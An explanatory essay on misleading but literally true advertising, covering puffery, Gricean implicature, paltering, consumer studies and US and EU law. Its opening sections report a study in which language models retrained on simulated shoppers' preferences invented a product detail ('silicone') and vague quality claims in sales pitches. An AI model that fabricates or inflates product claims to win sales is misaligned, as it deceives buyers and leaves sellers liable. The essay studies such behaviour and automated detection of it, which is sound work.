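# Technically true but misleading advertising: how inflated language deceives consumers and how automated detection works

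## False, misleading and merely promotional claims

An advertisement can mislead without stating anything false. Advertisers select favourable facts, omit qualifications, or use praise too vague for any fact to contradict, and buyers form false beliefs about the product. US law treats some of this as deception and tolerates some of it as ordinary salesmanship. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has jurisdiction over advertising for most products, has to distinguish the two. That work is now partly technical, because language models write a good deal of advertising copy and other language models check it.

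### Three pitches for one watch case

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave three versions of a language model the same description of a protective case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch. They asked each to write one paragraph that encourages customers to buy while staying true to the description. One version was the original model, and the other two were trained further on the pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. The original model's pitch invited readers to protect their watch and did not mention the case's material. One retrained model's pitch described the case as "made from high-quality materials". The other's included the phrase "soft and flexible silicone material", although the description never mentions silicone. El and Zou class the silicone pitch as clear misrepresentation and put the "high-quality" pitch in a gray area.

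The *literal content* of a sentence is what it states when taken at face value, for example that the case consists of silicone. An *implied claim* is a further factual claim that readers usually infer from an ad. The FTC's advice to small businesses gives the example of a mouthwash advertised as one that "kills the germs that cause colds". The ad doesn't say that the mouthwash prevents colds, but a reasonable reader will conclude that it does. Even the barest of the three watch-case pitches implies that the case fits the watch and protects it. That pitch also leaves out the material. According to the FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception, an omission can deceive, but not every omission does, even where the missing information would have helped buyers.

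A *misrepresentation* is a stated or implied claim about a product that the facts do not support. El and Zou did not have the watch case itself, only its *product record*, the description or data against which someone can check an ad. The comparison shows that the *generator*, the language model that writes the copy, added a detail for which it had no source. The detail may be true, since many watch cases are silicone. Determining whether it is false would require the case itself or its maker's specification.

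The seller could still be in trouble even if the claim is true. The FTC requires advertisers to have *substantiation*, or evidence for a factual claim, before the ad runs. Under the 1983 statement, an objective claim without a reasonable basis counts as deceptive because buyers assume it rests on some evidence. So a seller who publishes "silicone" because a model wrote it, without asking the manufacturer, has a problem even if the guess was right. A seller with the manufacturer's specification on file does not, although the record the model worked from didn't mention silicone in either case.

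*Puffery* is vague or exaggerated praise that the law treats as opinion no reasonable buyer relies on. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's guide *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, it is the only kind of claim that needs no substantiation, and it is either too subjective to measure or too exaggerated to believe. Another law firm's guide, Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), uses "the best pizza in the world" as its stock example. "High-quality materials" does not clearly fit either description. The claim is believable, and engineers do measure the quality of materials, though the phrase does not commit the seller to any particular measure.

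*Paltering* is the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues) distinguishes it from ordinary lying, because every statement is truthful, and from lying by omission, because the speaker actively misleads. For example, a 1970s advertisement for Carlton cigarettes truthfully claimed the lowest tar of any brand and listed rivals with 5 to 12 milligrams per cigarette, but left out Now, which had 1 milligram. *Identifying Misleading Advertising* (Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, 1981) found that 92% of people who read the ad believed the second-lowest brand had more than 1 milligram, compared with 40% of those who read a version listing the six closest rivals.

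### What would settle "high-quality materials"

It is unclear what would make the phrase true, because the description gives no information about the material and the phrase sets no threshold. A seller could defend it by pointing to a polymer that resists tearing, a longer life than other cases at the same price, or the absence of complaints. A critic could reject each of these as the wrong standard, and neither of them would be mistaken about the case itself.

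Buyers' expectations are easier to find out. Some readers will ignore the phrase because they expect such language in any product listing. Others will expect the case to last for years, or not to crack or irritate the skin, and a few may infer that it costs more to make than the cheaper case listed next to it. These are factual expectations that the case may fail to meet. The FTC lists durability and quality among the subjects on which claims are likely to affect what people buy, so these expectations also matter to the purchase.

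Russo and colleagues worked out what evidence would show that an ad's wording causes a false belief. They took ten magazine ads, each with a claim at odds with the facts, and compared the beliefs of people who saw the original ad, people who saw a version with the claim corrected, and people who saw no ad. One ad called a granola bar "wholesome", a word about as vague as "high-quality". The bar supplied on average 2% of the recommended daily allowance of eight nutrients, and the researchers counted as misled anyone who put the figure above 5%. By that measure, 82% of those who saw the original ad were misled, compared with 87% of those who saw no ad, because people already thought granola bars were nutritious.

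Removing the word "wholesome" brought the share down to 56%. Russo and colleagues concluded that the ad exploited a false belief it had not created, and they proposed counting this as a separate form of misleading advertising. They reached the same verdict on the Carlton ad, where 94% of people who had seen no ad also held the false belief. The distinction is useful, but the granola result is weak evidence for it because it compares only about 14 of 17 people with 9 of 16. Oddly, the result also implies that the ad without "wholesome" left people better informed than no ad did.

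The same design would work for the watch case. One group would read the full pitch, another would read it without "made from high-quality materials", and a third would see only the product's name. All three would estimate how long the case will last. If the full pitch produces higher estimates than the trimmed one, and the case wears out sooner than its readers expect, the phrase misleads. If the estimates match, the phrase is merely promotional. El and Zou showed generated descriptions to human participants, but asked which one would make them more likely to buy, not what the descriptions led them to believe. The "high-quality" pitch may be misleading, but this evidence doesn't establish that it is.

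### Four properties that come apart

Much confusion about such ads comes from treating four properties as one. A claim is *false* when it conflicts with the facts about the product. It is *unsupported by the record* when a particular document does not support it, which depends on how complete that document is. It is *vague* when its wording is too loose for any fact to settle whether it is true. An ad is *misleading* when it gives readers a false belief or, on Russo and colleagues' wider view, when it exploits a false belief they already hold. Russo and colleagues argued that a false claim is not always misleading, nor a misleading claim always false, since a false claim does no harm if nobody believes it and a true one can do a great deal.

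| One-line ad | False? | Unsupported by the record? | Vague? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The best pizza in the world" | No fact decides it | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Danish pastry", baked in the United States | Yes, at face value | Yes | No | Hardly anyone |
| "About 85 calories", for a banana with 101 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Chevy Nova, $3,823", beside a picture of a car that costs $3,948 | No | No | No | Yes |
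| "Wholesome", for a granola bar with few nutrients | No agreed standard decides it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by exploiting an existing belief |
| "Soft and flexible silicone", for the watch case | Unknown | Yes | No | Only if the case is something else |

The Danish pastry example comes from an old FTC decision, which held that an advertiser is not responsible for the few people who think all such pastry comes from Denmark. The car ad is the hardest of these cases for automated checking. Its price was accurate for a basic Nova, but the photograph showed one with striped tires, wheel covers and side molding. The text gave the price of each extra, so a reader could work out the total of $3,948. In Russo and colleagues' test, 65% of those who saw the ad came away with a misleadingly wrong price for the car in the picture, compared with none of those who had not seen it. Correcting the printed price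 cut the share to 16%. Every number in the ad would pass a comparison with Chevrolet's price list. A similar check would find no support for the pizza claim, although that claim deceives nobody.

### Counting a probe's mistakes

Misleading copy is a bigger concern now that AI tools let sellers generate large amounts of text with little effort. A seller can supply a few words or a single image, and Amazon reports that more than 900,000 sellers have used its listing tools and accept the resulting text with little or no editing about 90% of the time. Often no human chose the words, but sellers and advertisers are still responsible for them. Amazon has sellers agree that they have reviewed the text and that it is accurate. Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI's edits to their ads, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*.

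Nobody can read that much copy by hand, which explains the interest in probes. A *probe* is any automated test that labels whether a text misrepresents a product. El and Zou asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI large language model (LLM), a question about each pitch. This kind of probe is called an *LLM judge*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. The same few counts describe how well any probe performs. Suppose a probe screens 100 ads, of which 10 are truly misleading.

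| | Truly misleading | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of misleading ads among all the ads screened, here 10%. *Recall* is the share of misleading ads that the probe flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable ads that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged ads that are misleading, here 8 of 17, or 47%. Even with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, more than half of the ads the probe flags are acceptable.

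Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the probe. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

El and Zou's probe flagged between 0.91% and 2.60% of the sales pitches in their main experiment. A share of flagged pitches is not a base rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses, but it suggests trying a figure well below 10%. At a base rate of 2%, the probe in the table would flag on average 1.6 misleading ads and 9.8 acceptable ones in every hundred, and its precision would drop to 14%. To be right about even half of its flags, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%. (The 10% in the table is an invented figure. El and Zou's probe flagged so few pitches in all that its own false-positive rate cannot have been much above 2.6%.)

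The 9 false alarms are cases of *over-flagging*, which means marking ordinary, acceptable promotion as misleading. Their number depends partly on which acceptable ads the tester includes. Pizza slogans, for example, are easy to clear. It is harder to clear a *hard negative*, an acceptable ad that someone made or chose because it closely resembles a violating one. An example is a pitch that promises soft, flexible silicone for a case whose record lists silicone.

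All of these figures depend on first sorting the ads into misleading and not misleading, and that classification is disputed for gray-area copy. Suppose 5 of the 81 ads that the probe correctly let through make claims like "high-quality materials". If reviewers decide that these ads are misleading, the number of misleading ads rises from 10 to 15, and recall falls from 80% to 53% without any change to the probe.

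## How literally true wording creates false beliefs

A detergent ad promises cleaner clothes without saying what they will be cleaner than. Harris, in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, pointed out that the promise would be true even if the comparison were with washing in coal dust. Listeners assume the comparison is with other detergents, so they come to believe a claim about rival brands that the advertiser never stated and may have no evidence for.

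### Grice's account of the missing step

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, gave the best-known explanation of such conclusions in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, so they expect a speaker to give as much information as is needed, to say only what the speaker believes and has evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Grice called these expectations the maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner. When a remark, taken literally, seems to fall short of them, the listener infers what else the speaker must have meant. Grice called this additional meaning *implicature*, and most implied claims in advertising are implicatures.

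In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by has stated only where the garage is, but seems to be trying to help, and a closed garage would be no use. The driver therefore concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. The passer-by could still add "but it closed an hour ago" without contradiction. Grice treated this kind of cancellation as a mark of implicature, since a speaker cannot cancel the literal content of a sentence without contradiction.

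The same test separates what an ad states from what it implies. "Our toothpaste fights cavities, although it does not prevent them" is consistent, so "fights cavities" only implies prevention. "Our toothpaste prevents cavities, although it does not prevent them" contradicts itself because the first half states that the toothpaste prevents cavities.

Advertisers are only partly cooperative. They need readers to understand them, but they also want a sale, and they can choose true statements that help them get it. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. The driver can ask whether the garage is open, but a reader usually can't question an ad. If someone complains, the advertiser can argue that the ad's wording is literally true.

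Harris explained the same inferences through memory, arguing that people interpret what they hear using general knowledge, store the interpretation, and later cannot tell it from the original words. The two explanations are compatible, but Grice's gives trust a larger role. If readers fill in a claim because they assume cooperation, suspicion should weaken implied claims more than stated ones. A University of British Columbia dissertation, *Giving advertisers the benefit of the doubt* (2004), reports that pattern. Readers normally trusted the advertiser moderately, and implied claims worked as well as stated ones. When the experiment made readers suspicious of marketers in general, they formed less favorable beliefs from implied claims than from stated ones.

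### Hedges, juxtapositions and missing comparisons

A hedge weakens a claim's literal meaning but leaves much of its implication in place. A toothpaste "fights" cavities if it has any effect on decay, and a pill "may help" with colds as long as nobody can rule out a benefit. The reader assumes a seller would hardly mention cavities unless the toothpaste did something worthwhile about them, and ends up believing it prevents cavities.

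In *Memory for implied versus directly stated advertising claims*, Harris, Bechtold and colleagues (1989) had young adults read a story containing advertising slogans. Each slogan had a strong version, such as that Alka-Seltzer "stops" common aches, and a weak one, such as that it "helps lessen" them. In a multiple-choice test afterwards, readers who had seen a weak version often remembered the strong one, but seldom the reverse. Ordinary forgetting would produce mistakes in both directions, so this pattern suggests that readers had inferred the stronger claim and stored it in memory.

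An advertiser can also imply that a product causes a result by putting two sentences next to each other. Harris used two versions of an ad for an invented cold remedy called Eradicold. One stated that taking the pills as directed would get the listener through a winter without colds. The other urged listeners to get through the winter without colds and then, in a separate sentence, to take the pills. The second version contains no promise, but listeners connect the two instructions and infer that the pills prevent colds.

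Harris began publishing this series of experiments in 1977. In a typical one, university students heard 24 short taped ads, half of which stated the key claim and half of which implied it. They then rated 48 test sentences from "false" to "true" based on their memory of the ads. The students remembered the implied claims as facts, and often could not tell whether an ad had stated or implied a claim.

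This is good evidence of what people think an ad told them but weaker evidence of what they believe, because the products were fictitious and students could rate a sentence "true" simply because it matched the ad. The test sentences may also have suggested conclusions to the students. One stated that anyone who took Eradicold as directed would have no colds that winter, and a student who had not concluded this while listening might have done so on reading the sentence.

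Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, raised this second problem for incomplete comparisons like the one in the detergent ad. People who care about the purchase complete the comparison while they take in the ad, and the ad deceives them. Less involved people may complete it only when a researcher asks, so they appear to have been deceived by the ad when the question prompted their inference.

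In *Deception by implication*, Burke, DeSarbo and colleagues (1988) used control groups to partly address the problem that a question can itself prompt an inference. If it does, it should do so in the control groups too. They built computer-generated ads for hypothetical ibuprofen pain relievers and compared readers of the questionable claims with readers who saw either no information about the attribute or accurate information. Ads that expanded on a literally true claim still increased false beliefs about the brand, liking for it and intentions to buy it. Qualifying the expanded claim reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

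### "Up to 47%"

The phrase "up to" gives only a maximum. A window company's claim that customers save "up to 47%" is literally true if one house saved 47% and the rest saved much less. But readers want to know what they will save, and 47% is the only number on the page. They assume the advertiser chose a relevant figure, so they expect to save close to that much.

The FTC commissioned a test of this wording. For *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, Hastak and Murphy (2012) arranged interviews with 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five parts of the United States. Each homeowner saw one of three versions of a real print ad. The first version described the windows as "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The second dropped "up to". The third kept it and added a boxed sentence saying that the average owner saves about 25%. Excluding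 people who could not identify the product and brand left 344 respondents, about 115 for each version.

| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the ad's message as 47% savings, without "up to" | 36.0% | 47.8% | 27.0% |
| Described it as savings of up to 47% | 21.9% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Took the ad to mean that at least half of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
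| Personally believed that at least half would | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| Estimated average savings at 45% to 50% | 40.4% | 39.1% | 26.1% |
| Mean estimate of average savings | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

The first two rows come from an open question about what the ad said or suggested, asked before the interviewer had suggested any number. More people who saw "up to 47%" reported a flat 47% than repeated the qualifier. Removing "up to" raised the share reporting a flat 47% by 12 points. That difference falls just short of statistical significance in groups of this size, so the words may have some effect on how people describe the ad.

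The words "up to" did little to correct the belief that matters to a buyer, that 47% is a typical result. More people believed this with "up to" than without it, although the difference could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures excludes a reduction of more than about six percentage points in the share who believed it.

In Grice's terms, the boxed sentence in the third version is an attempt to cancel the implicature, and it had some effect. The share who believed that all or almost all users would save 47% fell from 26.3% to 13.0%, and more people estimated the average at 25%. Yet the mean estimate fell by less than one percentage point, perhaps because the new figure also raised some of the lowest guesses. Only 30 of the 115 people who saw the box could recall both the disclosure and its number, and 43% of those 30 still took the ad to mean that at least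 half of users would save about 47%.

Johar's second experiment fits this result. Inconspicuous qualifications deceived only the less involved readers, because avoiding the error takes detailed reading. Incomplete comparisons mislead readers who think about the ad, so an advertiser who uses both techniques can mislead attentive and inattentive readers of the same page.

### True statements around a missing fact

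A person selling a used car has had to call a mechanic twice in the past year because the car would not start. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5°F. Both statements are true, but the buyer assumes they answer the question and concludes that the car starts reliably.

Rogers and colleagues used this scenario to test whether sellers would palter. Each of 550 online participants chose between the truth and one misleading reply, and could earn a $1 bonus for a sale. The misleading reply was chosen by 71% of participants when it was a palter and 55% when it was a flat lie ("This car has never had problems"), even though the lie had an 80% chance of a sale and the palter only 60%. Participants also judged the palter more ethical. People apparently find it easier to mislead with true statements,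 which may partly explain why paltering is common.

A second experiment measured the effect on the listener. Eighty students played landowners negotiating face to face with a buyer, played by a trained assistant. The land was worth far more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When a student asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, for example, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

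Among students who heard the truth, 92% believed that the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The last two figures were too close to distinguish paltering from lying. The palter also lowered the average price students would accept to $46.5 million, compared with $53.6 million for those who heard the truth and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie.

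These numbers overstate the palter's own effect. The students already knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm, and the experiment had no group in which the buyer gave no answer. Some students would probably have expected houses anyway, just as most people already held the false belief that the Carlton ad exploited. Advertisers also rarely answer a direct question from one reader. Still, the experiment shows that a true but evasive answer can leave a false belief as firmly in place as a lie.

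Because there are doubts about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors, it matters who collected the data for these results. The Many Co-Authors project records who collected the data in Gino's joint papers. In its *Living #49*, three of the other four authors state that Gino was not involved in data collection for either experiment, and the fourth does not know.

### True attributes that are beside the point

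"No cholesterol" on a bottle of vegetable oil is true, but it is equally true of the other vegetable oils on the shelf. A shopper who assumes that the seller is saying something relevant may conclude that other oils contain cholesterol, and may also conclude that this one is low in fat, although it is almost pure fat. Hastak and Mazis, in a 2011 typology of truthful but misleading claims, distinguish false inferences about the attribute an ad mentions from false inferences about a different attribute. The "up to 47%" ad leads to the first kind, and the shopper's conclusion about fat is an example of the second.

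Technical details can work in a similar way. A reader who doesn't understand an ingredient may reason that the advertiser would not name it unless it mattered. *Consumers have mixed reactions to puffery in advertising* reports studies by Xu and Wyer (2010) of product descriptions that seem important but are inconsequential or even meaningless. These descriptions raised evaluations among readers who felt less knowledgeable than others. When such readers failed to see the point, they could easily assume that an expert would see it.

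The tactic can backfire. In the University of Illinois' *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds*, Xu said that consumers who suspect an attempt to manipulate them with useless information may react negatively and lose trust. As in the dissertation on suspicion, the inference weakens once consumers stop assuming that the advertiser is trying to inform them.

### Praise with a factual core

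"Made from high-quality materials" is vague, but it can still suggest a fact about the product, because some materials do last longer or resist wear better than others. If an ad describes a watch case this way, a reader may reason that the seller knows what the case is made of and would not call the cheapest plastic high-quality. The reader may then expect the case to outlast an ordinary one.

Such praise can be informative even without evidence behind it. *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) presents an economic model in which a seller who talks up one strength gives up the chance to talk up another. Buyers in the model respond sensibly, learning about the product from what the seller chooses to emphasize. Praise for a case's materials attracts people who care about materials and puts off people who infer that its other qualities, such as its looks, are less impressive.

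That defense depends on the seller knowing which strength is real. The language model that called the watch case's materials high-quality had only a product description, which did not mention the materials. Its choice of emphasis therefore carried no information about the case, but a reader would assume it came from someone who had handled one.

Expectations can also change how people judge a product once they have it. Hoffman (2006), in *The Best Puffery Article Ever*, a law article that reviews the marketing research, describes an experiment by Olson and Dover with coffee deliberately overbrewed to make it bitter. Some participants first saw a claim that the coffee had "no bitterness". After drinking it, they were significantly more likely than the others to believe that it wasn't bitter. This claim is more specific than most puffery, and a court might well treat it as factual. Still, the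 result suggests that using a product doesn't always correct a false impression, even about something as easy to judge as bitterness. Correction may be harder for a claim about the durability of a watch case, which takes months to judge.

### The case that buyers discount praise

Most people know that advertisers exaggerate. In a survey by the research firm Lab42, reported in MarketingProfs' *3 in 4 say claims in ads are exaggerated*, 57.4% of consumers called advertising claims somewhat exaggerated, 19.0% called them very exaggerated, and only 2.8% called them very accurate.

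The *persuasion knowledge model*, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, describes what people do with this awareness. Over a lifetime, people learn what sellers want and which tactics sellers use, and recognizing a tactic changes what it means to them. A buyer who recognizes "high-quality materials" as a stock sales phrase no longer reads it as information about a watch case, and can ignore it, hold it against the seller, or allow for some exaggeration. Friestad and Wright did not claim that buyers always succeed at this, since a buyer has to notice the tactic and have attention to spare.

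Economists also argue, in Hoffman's summary, that buyers who are repeatedly disappointed by hyped goods learn to disbelieve hype, and that competitors help give sellers who rely on it a bad reputation. Some economists add that regulation would make matters worse, because buyers would overestimate how well the law protected them and become less careful. Courts reach a similar conclusion by assuming that reasonable buyers ignore puffery, but Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, calls that assumption mostly unsupportable.

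Even if buyers discounted sellers' praise accurately on average, some would still be misled, because the discount would be too small for sellers who misuse the praise. Suppose that watch cases sold without praise last two years, while half of those called "high-quality" last four years and half last one. An experienced buyer correctly expects the "high-quality" cases to last two and a half years on average, and so prefers them. Half the time, that buyer gets a case that lasts one year instead of one that lasts two.

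### What happens when researchers test it

Many people believe puffery. Hoffman cites a study by Rotfeld and Rotzoll of nationally distributed commercials, which found that people believed 39.6% of puffing claims on average. The claim that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice" convinced 69%. In later work, Rotfeld and Rotzoll found that people believed vague praise about as often as factual claims. For instance, they believed a promise of "fast and gentle" relief about as often as the claim to be the brand children's doctors recommend most. This suggests that people don't discount claims for being vague.

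These figures suggest that buyers don't ignore puffery, but they don't show deception, since Head & Shoulders may actually lather nicely. The early study is more reassuring about the facts implied by such praise, because people believed only 11% of the facts that the commercials implied.

That 11% seems to conflict with Harris's experiments, in which students readily took implied claims for facts. Much of the difference may arise because Harris asked what people remembered from an ad, while Rotfeld and Rotzoll asked what they believed. Someone can understand an implied claim and still reject it. Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, who study misleading health advertising, note that no standards exist for assessing how well consumers detect and then reject misinformation, which makes results like these hard to compare.

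In the window study, Hastak and Murphy asked the same people what the ad meant and whether they believed it. Of those who saw "up to 47%", 48.2% took the ad to mean that at least half of users would save about that much, and 43.0% believed this themselves, so belief was nearly as common as the interpretation. People allowed for some exaggeration, but their mean estimate of average savings, 37%, was still well above the 25% in the boxed disclosure. A precise number preceded by "proven" may be unusually convincing, so the result does not apply directly to vaguer praise.

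A claim can also still influence people who discount it. In a 2006 study of exaggerated advertising claims, Cowley found that people rated such claims less credible than factual ones but still evaluated the brand more favorably after seeing them. This is a problem for the discounting view, because the readers had noticed the exaggeration.

More recent evidence comes from real purchases. Slogans rarely change, so it is difficult to separate a famous slogan's effect from its brand's reputation. Michael Thomas, a marketing professor, avoided this problem by studying Airbnb, where most hosts have no brand. According to the University of Missouri (2026), he found that puffery can meaningfully shape decisions involving real money, even when the seller is unknown. The study, which the African Marketing Confederation identifies as "Does puffery sell? Evidence from Airbnb", suggests that buyers do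 not simply ignore such language. It does not establish that the guests were deceived, because a host who praises a cabin may be drawing attention to a real strength, as in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model.

### Where discounting fails

Xu and Wyer's results suggest that buyers who feel less expert than the rest of an ad's audience have trouble discounting its claims. Age also makes a difference, though not a simple one. Hoffman cites research in which young adults confused implications with direct assertions 55% to 80% of the time, but became better than older adults at distinguishing the two when they had time to study the ads.

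Warnings alone may not help consumers much. Harris and a colleague had some participants practice finding unwarranted inferences in sample ads during a short training session. These participants later distinguished stated from implied claims better than a control group that had practiced something unrelated. Participants who only heard or read instructions about the problem did no better than those who received none. General awareness that ads exaggerate is more like those instructions than like practice, so it may not help much either.

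In a study that Hoffman reviews, Haan and Berkey found that experience with a product was the most important factor in whether people believed puffery about it. Hoffman uses this finding to answer the economists, because repeated purchases seem to strengthen belief when they should correct it. A less troubling explanation is that people tend to keep buying products they like, and a satisfied customer who agrees that a yogurt is delicious is reporting an experience. The finding is a problem mainly when buyers also trust claims they have not tested by using the product, such as claims about a familiar yogurt's effect on health.

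The type of product determines how much buyers can learn from a mistake. Someone who dislikes a snack can buy a different one next week. People rarely buy watch cases, windows or mattresses, and the faults may appear only after years, when the buyer no longer remembers the ad. Even buyers who are disappointed right away don't reliably punish the seller. In one experiment that Hoffman describes, people who received a pen worse than its exaggerated ad had promised thought less of the advertiser and were less inclined to buy again. In another, overstated descriptions led people to rate the product higher afterwards than realistic or modest ones did.

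Readers are best at discounting claims that are obviously exaggerated. Haan and Berkey found that people were less likely to believe a claim like "There's a smile in every Hershey Bar" than praise such as "good" or "best". For claims that a product was good, better or best, 39% to 41% of respondents found the claim believable and 27% to 34% found it unbelievable. Grice's account explains the difference, because nobody could mean the Hershey slogan literally and readers therefore see that the advertiser is being playful. "High-quality materials" belongs with the ordinary praise, since it is true of many products and gives a reader no exaggeration to notice.

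## How the law separates exaggeration from deception

Buyers believe much of ordinary sales praise, so the law has to define when a seller is responsible for those beliefs. American, European and British authorities use different tests, and the same wording can count as opinion under one and as an unproven factual claim under another. The phrase "Made from high-quality materials", from the watch-case pitch, is hard to classify under any of them.

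### The FTC's three-part test

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, an ad is deceptive if it contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if that representation or omission is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the ad actually deceived anyone.

For the watch case, the FTC would first work out what the phrase claims. If the claim is express, such as "silicone", the word itself establishes the meaning. If it is implied, the FTC first looks at the whole ad, including the placement of phrases and the type of transaction. If the ad doesn't make the meaning clear enough, the FTC requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers would infer the claim. If the pitch said that high-quality materials keep a watch safe "year after year", the FTC could probably read it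 as a durability claim without a survey. It would be more likely to need a survey if "high-quality materials" stood alone.

If an ad has two reasonable readings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC presumes that any meaning the seller intended is reasonable. For an ad aimed at a particular group, such as doctors or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond. Accurate fine print may not correct a false headline, since many reasonable people read only the headline.

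The FTC considers puffery at this second stage. It generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, along with subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. But whether praise counts as puffery also depends on the surrounding text. The seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase, alongside the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims, would make people more inclined to believe that the antenna was better than others.

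The watch-case seller would rarely succeed by arguing that its claim was immaterial, because the FTC expects quality and durability to matter to buyers. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, and infers that implied claims are material if the seller meant to make them. Where it cannot presume materiality, it can rely on a consumer survey, credible testimony, or evidence that products with the advertised feature cost more.

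Deciding what a claim means also determines whether the seller needed to substantiate it, because puffery needs no substantiation. The FTC is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because the sellers depend on repeat business. That caution would hardly help the seller of a watch case, which people seldom buy.

### What a competitor has to prove

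Businesses can also sue each other for false advertising under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal statute. In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), Judge Jolly, writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, listed what the plaintiff must prove. The ad must contain a false or misleading statement of fact about a product. The statement must have deceived a substantial segment of potential customers, or be capable of deceiving them, and the deception must be material. The product must be in interstate commerce, and the plaintiff must have suffered an injury or be likely to suffer one.

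The evidence a plaintiff needs depends on whether the ad is literally false or false only by implication. If a seller advertises a polyurethane case as silicone, the ad is *literally false*, and the court assumes that it misled buyers. If the ad is ambiguous, or true but misleading, the plaintiff must show how consumers actually react to it. Judges may not rely on their own impression, so they usually decide these cases of *implied falsity* on the basis of a consumer survey. A plaintiff who wants money must prove that the ad actually deceived people. One who only wants a court order to stop the ad must show that it tends to deceive, which still requires evidence that it misled at least some consumers.

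This burden is heavier than the FTC's, since the agency can often identify an implied claim from the ad alone. A rival suing the watch-case seller might lose before a survey became relevant. Jolly describes an actionable statement as a specific and measurable claim that evidence could prove false, and "high-quality materials" is not measurable on its own. The rival would have to argue that the rest of the advertising gave the phrase a definite meaning, as Pizza Hut argued about a competitor's slogan.

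### "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza."

Papa John's adopted this slogan in 1995 and later used it to end ads that compared its ingredients with those of other chains. In the ads, the company claimed that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes while competitors used remanufactured tomato paste. It also claimed that it made its dough with filtered water while the "biggest chain" used tap water, and that it gave its yeast several days to work while others used frozen or same-day dough.

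Pizza Hut did not dispute these facts but argued, with evidence, that they made no difference to the pizza. By the time the two sauces reached a pizza, their consistency and water content were essentially the same. Consumers said they preferred fresh dough to frozen, but in taste tests they could not tell them apart. If Pizza Hut was right, the ads were paltering.

A jury found the slogan, the sauce ads and the dough ads misleading. The trial court then barred Papa John's from describing its pizza or ingredients as "better" and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75 for the cost of corrective advertising. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment.

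Jolly first considered the slogan alone and concluded that it was puffery. People's tastes differ, so nobody can quantify "better" when it describes food, and joining two opinions does not produce a fact. The ruling describes two forms of puffery: a boast that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on, and a claim of superiority so vague that it can only be an opinion.

The comparison ads gave buyers specific reasons why the ingredients were "better", so a reasonable consumer would take the slogan to mean that fresh tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water produced a better pizza. Jolly therefore treated the slogan in those ads as a misleading statement of fact. That finding did not extend to the slogan's other uses. Only 31 of the 278 print and television ads even arguably belonged to the misleading sauce and dough campaigns, and Pizza Hut had no evidence that the slogan by itself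 reminded people of those campaigns.

Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the misleading message affected what people bought. The trial court had excluded its survey about the slogan, and its two other surveys concerned taste-test ads that the jury had cleared. Pizza Hut also cited Papa John's own study, in which 48% of respondents believed the company had better ingredients than other national chains. Jolly rejected this evidence because the belief could have come from eating the pizza. His objection is sound, and a comparison group that had not seen the ads, like the one Russo and colleagues used for magazine ads, would have helped answer it.

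The FTC might have reached a different result on the same facts. Pizza Hut argued that Papa John's executives wanted people to think the company used better ingredients. Jolly did not accept that intention as evidence that consumers relied on the message, but the FTC would infer from it that the message was material.

The legal status of the watch-case phrase could change in the same way. Suppose the seller wrote that the case is made from high-quality materials "because we cure our silicone twice", but the second curing made no difference to the finished case. The statement about curing would be true, but it would give "high-quality" a specific and misleading meaning.

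### Correct information that deceives under EU law

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) treats an ad as misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually ...". Either way, the deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's composition, its price or the results to expect from it. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision, such as buying the product, that they would not otherwise have made. Because the directive covers an ad's overall presentation, it would easily apply to the Chevrolet ad that printed the correct price of a basic car beside a picture of a more expensive one. A separate article covers omissions of information that buyers need, and allows for the space or time limits of the medium.

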